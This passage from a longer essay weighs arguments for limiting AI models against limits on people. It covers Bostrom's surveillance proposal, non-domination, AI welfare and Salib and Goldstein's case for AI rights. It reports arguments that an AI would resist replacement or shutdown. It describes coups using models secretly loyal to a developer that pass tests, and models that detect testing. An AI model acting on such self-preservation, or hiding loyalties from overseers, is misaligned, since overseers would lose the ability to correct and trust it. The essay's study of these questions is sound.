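Bostrom calls those few people the "apocalyptic residual". Persuading some of them to change their minds would help little. He estimates that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. If one user could destroy civilisation, 4,000 willing users would be as dangerous as 8,000, and if it took 100,000 users, neither group would be large enough. Cutting the number from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the technology needs between 4,000 and 8,000 users, which is a small part of the possible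 range.

### Policing people before they act

Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against something like easy-to-make nuclear weapons would require preventive policing, with people watched closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. It would also require strong global governance, since a single country that refused to watch its citizens could put everyone else at risk.

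Bostrom's illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI programs interpret the recordings and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and programs watch the officers. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

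Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion, which is below 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries and slightly above it at market exchange rates. The $140 is a possible future price for the cameras and computing, not an estimate of what the system would have cost in 2019. He adds that the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

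He does not recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The possibility that it is true is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he explicitly declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against them.

### Abuse and permanent tyranny

Bostrom lists the main dangers himself. A dictator could use the system to crush any rebellion. Even in a democracy, an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone, and people who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If the wrong group captured a world government, no other country would be left as an example of a better way to live, and political progress might end for good.

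Bostrom doubts that a government would have time to build the system after a threat appeared. Building it would take years, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's results within days of their publication. One compromise is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on.

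He has three replies. Designers could divide control, so that the system worked only with the permission of several independent bodies and showed each official only what that person needed to know. Building the system carefully in quiet times might also keep frightened governments from rushing through a worse one after an attack. And preventing mass destruction might justify surveillance even if it made tyranny more likely.

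Divided control would protect people only while the bodies sharing it stayed independent, and a ruler who controlled the courts and the police might soon control those bodies too. Bostrom concedes that such a design might not work in practice. His argument supports stopping only acts that almost everyone condemns, but a government could use the cameras that detect secret bomb workshops to find secret meetings of the opposition.

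The last reply depends on how the two disasters compare. Losing 15% of its people would be terrible, but civilisation could probably recover, whereas it might never escape a world government with total surveillance. If the likely alternative were human extinction, the case for risking such a government would be much stronger.

### False alarms

Bostrom says less about mistakes. He mentions that, without full surveillance, a government might lock up anyone judged, on unreliable evidence, to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects the public would support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed.

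A surveillance system might struggle to be even that accurate, because plotters are so rare. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million and the world has 8 billion people, so there are 8,000 plotters. Suppose also that in a year the system flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Then:

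plotters flagged = 8,000 × 0.99 = 7,920

innocent people flagged = 7,999,992,000 × 0.001 ≈ 8 million

The system would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter, even though it would correctly clear 99.9% of innocent people. To reach Bostrom's ratio of 100 to one, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.01% of innocent people, which is still about 800,000 people. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent people each day instead of each year, it would raise 8 million false alarms a day, and the average person would face one about every three years.

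The system would also miss 80 plotters, each of whom might destroy a city. Its operators could catch more of them by treating weaker signs as suspicious, but that would cause more false alarms. After a single failure, they would face great pressure to do so.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the High-tech Panopticon, an officer first watches the recording and may just ask for an explanation. If officers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion. That is far fewer than the software wrongly flagged, but review would only help this much if officers didn't repeat the software's mistakes. A chemistry teacher preparing a demonstration might look just as suspicious to an officer as to the software. The teacher would also find it hard to prove that they had no plan to cause harm, especially if the evidence was secret.

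Narrower measures would produce far fewer false alarms. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain biology laboratories, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy the machines. If 100,000 people worked in such laboratories, a check with the same 0.1% error rate would wrongly flag about 100 of them, few enough for investigators to interview each one and hear appeals. These measures would help only while the dangerous technique still needed a specialised laboratory, which Bostrom thinks could be the case for several years.

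## Whether the argument for limiting machines carries over to people

Developers, officials and voters have limited machines and people for similar reasons, but with very different checks on their decisions.

| Case | What was limited | Who decided | Criterion | Review | How the limit could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model's knowledge of dangerous biology | The developer | The developer's view of what is dangerous | None required | Fine-tuning, or access to a fuller version |
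| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Public access to help with hacking, biology and building AI | Anthropic | The company's judgement, stricter than its written thresholds | Outside testing, but no independent appeal | Vetting, or looser classifiers |
| June recall | Foreigners' use of both models, and in practice everyone's | US Commerce Department | "Unacceptable" risk, with no published test | Talks with officials | New safeguards and promises, after 18 days |
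| Military use | Autonomous warfare and mass surveillance with Claude | Anthropic, by contract | Claude's reliability and gaps in the law | Courts, but only of the Pentagon's response | Anthropic's agreement, or another supplier |
| Cryptography | Publication of attacks and, reportedly, research | AI companies, reportedly at the NSA's request | Danger to codes in use | No published independent assessment | No public conditions |
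| Computing power (proposed) | Large training runs | Governments, or a council led by the US and China | Amount of computation | Inspections, but little outside check on the council | Licences, or agreement among experts |
| Powerful citizens | Residence, donations or wealth | Athenian voters; legislatures | Any reason; a fixed sum | None for ostracism; courts for donation caps | Ten years or a recall; repeal or a court ruling |
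| Voters, and everyone | The vote; privacy (proposed) | Registrars; a government | A literacy test; suspicious behaviour | Weak for voters before 1965; officers for alarms | The Voting Rights Act; no stated end to surveillance |

In nearly every case, the people who set the limit acted on what somebody might do, without proof of harm. They often had a stake in the result too. Anthropic sells the models it restricts, the NSA breaks codes, and the Athenians who voted to exile a politician included his rivals. The cases differ most in whether people can get a limit reviewed. An American donor can challenge a contribution cap in the Supreme Court, while a biologist whose questions a classifier blocks can only complain to the company that built it.

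### The argument in four steps

People who favour these limits mostly rely on some version of the same argument:

1. An agent could do grave and irreversible harm.
2. Nobody can verify that it has no intention of doing so.
3. A limit would cost less than the risk it removes.
4. Others may therefore limit what the agent can do.

Nothing in the argument mentions machines, so anyone who accepts it for AI must also accept it for a person in the same position, or identify a relevant difference between the two.

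The comparison of costs can be written as:

p × H × r > C

Here p is the chance that the agent would do the harm, H is how bad the harm would be, r is the share of the risk that the limit removes, and C is how serious the limit's drawbacks are. These drawbacks include the losses of people who wanted the agent's help, any wrong to the agent itself, and the danger of giving somebody the power to impose limits. Advocates of a limit tend to forget the last two.

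For a model such as Mythos 5, the premises about harm and intentions are fairly strong. It can break into well-defended software, and tests don't reliably predict its behaviour because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. The premise that a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks is weaker, since r may be tiny. Anthropic says other companies' models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's research. If so, recalling Fable 5 removed hardly any risk, however large H was.

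A company's intentions are easier to check than a model's, because investigators can read its emails, question its staff and protect whistleblowers. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless treated intentions as irrelevant when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. If intentions don't matter, the argument applies to every supplier that trains its own model.

States can do more harm than any company, and they have hidden their intentions successfully, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. But a state strong enough to be that dangerous can also resist, so forcing a limit on it might lead to war. Limits on powerful states therefore depend mostly on their consent.

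For a rich individual, the premise about grave and irreversible harm is the doubtful one, because researchers disagree about how much policy money buys, and a later legislature can usually repeal a bad law. The argument can still justify a cap on donations, which is a small burden on the donor, but it supports exile much less. It becomes stronger if the person's fortune includes control of a leading AI company, because their power then no longer depends only on what money can buy.

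### Distrusting other people's values

Hardly anyone's intentions can be fully verified, so that premise could justify suspicion of almost everyone. Carlsmith follows this reasoning to its conclusion in the January 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*.

Carlsmith starts with Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might, with enough power, fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. More generally, two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary life and very different ones at the extremes. An AI that searches every possible arrangement of matter for the one that best fits a slightly wrong goal will probably choose something far from ordinary life. That arrangement may satisfy the right goal no better than one picked at random.

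People's goals also differ from one another. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition, or with happiness in a simulated world. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, while a negative utilitarian wants as little suffering as possible. The two agree on most everyday choices, but with unlimited power one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it of life. Someone who took this reasoning far enough would trust nobody with the future, not even themselves a year from now, since they might read a book that changes their mind.

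Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, arguing that many people, given such power, would probably produce a far better world than an AI indifferent to human beings, and that human values might converge if people had time to reflect. Much of the fear comes from imagining any single agent with total power. People have never all wanted the same things, and they manage to live together partly because nobody can impose their ideal on everyone else. Carlsmith therefore suggests treating AI alignment as partly a balance-of-power problem.

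A reader commenting on the essay argues that if adding powerful agents with different values always made existing people worse off, ordinary population growth would harm them, and it doesn't seem to. The reader allows that AIs might be an exception if they formed a natural coalition against humans.

Carlsmith also warns that having many competing AIs may not protect people. If all of them were indifferent to people and far stronger, they might make deals with one another and leave people out. People need some power of their own, or allies who have it. The best reason to treat a billionaire differently from a superintelligence seems to be that the billionaire still needs employees, customers and courts, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

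### Power that nobody uses

The four-step argument depends on a forecast of harm, but the philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to limit power even when nobody expects harm. On his view, people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". He called this idea "anti-power" in 1996 and freedom as non-domination in 1997.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a slave whose master is kind and rarely interferes. If freedom means only being left alone, this slave is fairly free, and becomes freer by learning how to keep the master in a good mood. Many people find that absurd, because the master could start whipping the slave tomorrow. Similarly, a colony that its empire mostly ignores may gain freedom by becoming independent, even if its own government then passes more laws.

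Critics reply that this just means people want to be secure against interference. Pettit answers that it matters how they get that security. A kind master may be unlikely to interfere but is still a master, so the remedy is to reduce the master's power instead of improving the master's character. Bostrom's choice between capability control and motivation selection has the same structure. Philosophers still dispute whether someone who never uses their power over others dominates them, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

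Not all power over others is arbitrary. On one account, power stops being arbitrary when it is reliably controlled by rules that everyone concerned knows; on another, the people subject to it must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, so Bob can refuse her a drink tonight only because she arranged it.

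Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter fails on both counts, since it relied on no published test and gave the models' users no say. Anthropic also holds arbitrary power when it decides which hospitals get Mythos, even if it decides well. A donation cap that a legislature sets and courts can review does much better. Non-domination therefore supports some limits on the rich, but it weighs against leaving those limits to an official's discretion.

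Ruling out arbitrary power offers less protection against too many limits. If fair and public rules governed every detail of life, nobody would have arbitrary power, but few people would want to live under them. Bostrom's surveillance system could be just as oppressive even if nobody abused it.

### Moral status

The most obvious difference is that people have rights, so a government may not jail an innocent person just because p × H × r exceeds C. An AI may have similar protection if it has interests that matter for its own sake, but nobody knows whether it does. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, cites estimates of at least 4.5% for the chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50% for 2050.

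Long, Sebo and Sims argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that there is a moderately strong conflict between keeping AI safe and treating it well. Safety researchers confine, deceive, monitor and alter AI systems, and most people would object to doing these things to a human. Bradley and Saad, in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, list ten wrongs that developers would have to show they were not committing against a system that deserved moral consideration. Two of them, confinement and stunting, correspond closely to Bostrom's methods of capability control.

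The list also includes brainwashing. If it can be wrong to limit what an AI does, it can also be wrong to train it to want what its makers want. Most people would think it worse to rewrite a prisoner's desires than to keep the prisoner locked up. Moral status is therefore an objection to both capability restriction and motivation selection, and possibly a stronger objection to motivation selection.

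Many restrictions on AI would not wrong the model in any obvious way, because they fall on its users. For example, offering Mythos 5 only to approved customers takes nothing from the model. Unlearning and deletion are more troubling, since they change or end something that already exists. Data filtering is harder to classify. Like a child whom adults keep out of school, the model never had the missing knowledge, but unlike the child, it did not exist when developers made the decision.

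*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that moral consideration is compatible with oversight, interruption and correction. It recommends reversible changes and as little permanent deletion as possible, and it warns that a system's strong refusal to be deleted does not prove that it has welfare. This is sensible advice under uncertainty, because keeping a copy of the weights before altering them is a small burden compared with the possible wrong, and researchers can do it without releasing a dangerous model to the public.

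*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, mentions that other protections for AI systems, such as granting them autonomy or avoiding intrusive oversight, might leave people with fewer ways to contain them. It also raises the opposite danger, that governments will settle on safety rules early and find them hard to change if AI welfare turns out to matter.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) tries to reduce the conflict by arguing that states resembling welfare, if AI systems have them, will affect behaviour whether or not they matter morally, so safety researchers have their own reason to measure them. That is a good case for research, but a safety researcher who found such a state might decide to suppress it.

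### Consent, testing and copying

Citizens can have a say in the limits placed on them. A donor who dislikes a cap on campaign contributions, for example, can vote against the legislators who passed it. An AI model has no such say, and its agreement would be poor evidence of consent because its developer could have trained it to agree.

This difference justifies some limits on people and undermines others. Someone who failed Brennan's voting exam could not vote to abolish it, but could still ask, as Estlund does, who made the others boss. The British hospital that lost access to Mythos 5 in June had no vote in the United States. Both were in some ways closer to the model's position than to the donor's.

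Machines and people differ more clearly in how they can be tested. A developer can copy a model, run the same test thousands of times, and compare versions with and without a safeguard, which nobody can do with a person. There are also far fewer models to test. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 8 million innocent people under worldwide surveillance, but it would produce an average of 0.1 false alarms among 100 harmless models. A developer can also investigate a flagged model for weeks without detaining anybody.

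Copying also makes a missed danger much worse, because every copy of a model has the same flaw, while a dangerous person is only one person. Even someone who thinks people and machines deserve equal moral concern can therefore reasonably require proof of safety before releasing a powerful model but not before letting a person leave home.

### Punishment, and the case for AI rights

Most laws leave people able to commit crimes and threaten to punish them if they do. When the threat deters people, it lowers p and leaves less risk for a limit to remove. It does not deter everyone, and the people Bostrom worries about most would accept their own deaths. But it deters enough people to make general restrictions unnecessary for most crimes.

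In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that threats can't deter an AI that has nothing to lose. They have in mind future systems about as capable as people, with somewhat different goals. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI expects this and has good reason to resist, and people have good reason to act first. This puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each attacks although both would be better off at peace.

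Extra penalties would change little for a system that already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would help either. People could withdraw the right later, and the AI would know that. The right would also benefit the AI only at its owner's expense.

They propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The law already gives these rights to corporations, which are also non-human and pursue their own goals. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use for its own purposes. Each trade would benefit both sides, and a long series of trades could be worth far more than defeating the other side. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, as in Carlsmith's example of two rival countries.

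Even without trade, war is wasteful. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% on average, so any peaceful division that gives each more than that is better for both. Trade makes peace even more valuable and gives the AI wealth that a court could take away. This resembles Bostrom's idea of controlling an AI through incentives, with property in place of secret reward tokens.

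The main objection to giving an AI rights is that it could use them to become too powerful to punish. It could buy computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to a system weak enough to control, or to one already strong enough to defeat humanity easily. For systems in between, they expect conflict to be practically certain without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. They concede that a delay could make the eventual conflict more destructive if the AI grew stronger in the meantime.

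People and an AI might keep trading even if the AI did every job better. Salib and Goldstein compare the AI to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That half hour would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. An AI short of computing power might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to survive, it might prefer to do the work itself and take the energy.

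Salib and Goldstein's reply depends heavily on the claim that conflict is nearly certain without rights. If boxes, limited permissions and monitoring could keep a moderately powerful system under control, giving it property would add a danger. They also keep many restrictions. They would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, keep comprehensive secrets or improve themselves without human oversight, and they suggest banning AI systems from buying weapons or political influence. So their plan adds a way to deter AI systems but still relies on someone being able to enforce limits on what those systems can do.

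It also faces political resistance. MINT Lab notes that some US states have already moved to ban AI personhood.

### Who limits the people who set limits

A body that could switch off the world's AI chips could also do grave harm, and nobody could be sure of its intentions. The same four steps would lead to the conclusion that somebody should limit it. Whoever did so would need power over that body, so the argument would apply to them too.

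AI may make this problem harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wants to seize a country normally needs help from soldiers and officials, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their work. A head of government might replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. A developer might supply the army with systems that are secretly loyal to the developer, pass the army's tests, and act on that loyalty later. A few officials or executives might use exclusive access to the strongest models to plan and hack better than everyone else.

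Keeping strong models from the public creates the danger that comes with exclusive access. Approving more users reduces their advantage over everybody else, but gives more people the chance to misuse the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the strongest systems among several independent groups, such as different branches of government. They also want developers to set rules that bind their own leaders, and to check models for hidden loyalties.

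Dividing power among several bodies is the oldest answer, and it works only while each can act without the others' permission. If the army, the courts and the inspectors all relied on one company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect all of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. The Pentagon had other suppliers during its dispute with Anthropic, but competition protects the public less if every supplier has to accept the same terms.

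Published criteria make it easier to see when an authority has exceeded its powers. A limit stated in FLOP can be checked, while "unacceptable risk" gives developers and judges little to check. But publication is not enough by itself. Southern states published their voting laws, and registrars still gave white and Black applicants different tests.

Appeals address that problem if the judge is independent and the people affected can bring a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of republican government adds that officials should give reasons for their decisions and defend them in public. For AI, that would mean hearing users as well as developers. But an appeal can take too long to help. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's March designation in November. For urgent dangers, the best compromise is probably to act first and hear the company soon afterwards, as the EU's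 AI Act allows.

An expiry date means that whoever wants to keep a limit has to justify it again. An ostracised Athenian could come home after ten years without proving that he had become harmless. With an expiry date on secrecy in cryptography, officials would have to explain periodically why a finding still had to stay secret. But an expiry date protects people only if someone other than the authority in charge decides on renewal. A treaty run by two powerful states has the same weakness, because those in charge would judge their own limits. Letting a limit lapse automatically is also dangerous if the risk remains and companies have spent years buying chips to use once the limit ends.

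None of these answers requires a final authority that nobody can check. Courts can overrule ministers, legislators can change the laws that courts apply, and voters can replace legislators. Because these groups can restrain one another, supervision doesn't require an endless series of supervisors. But this works only if those in power still need other people to carry out their orders, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI could end that need.
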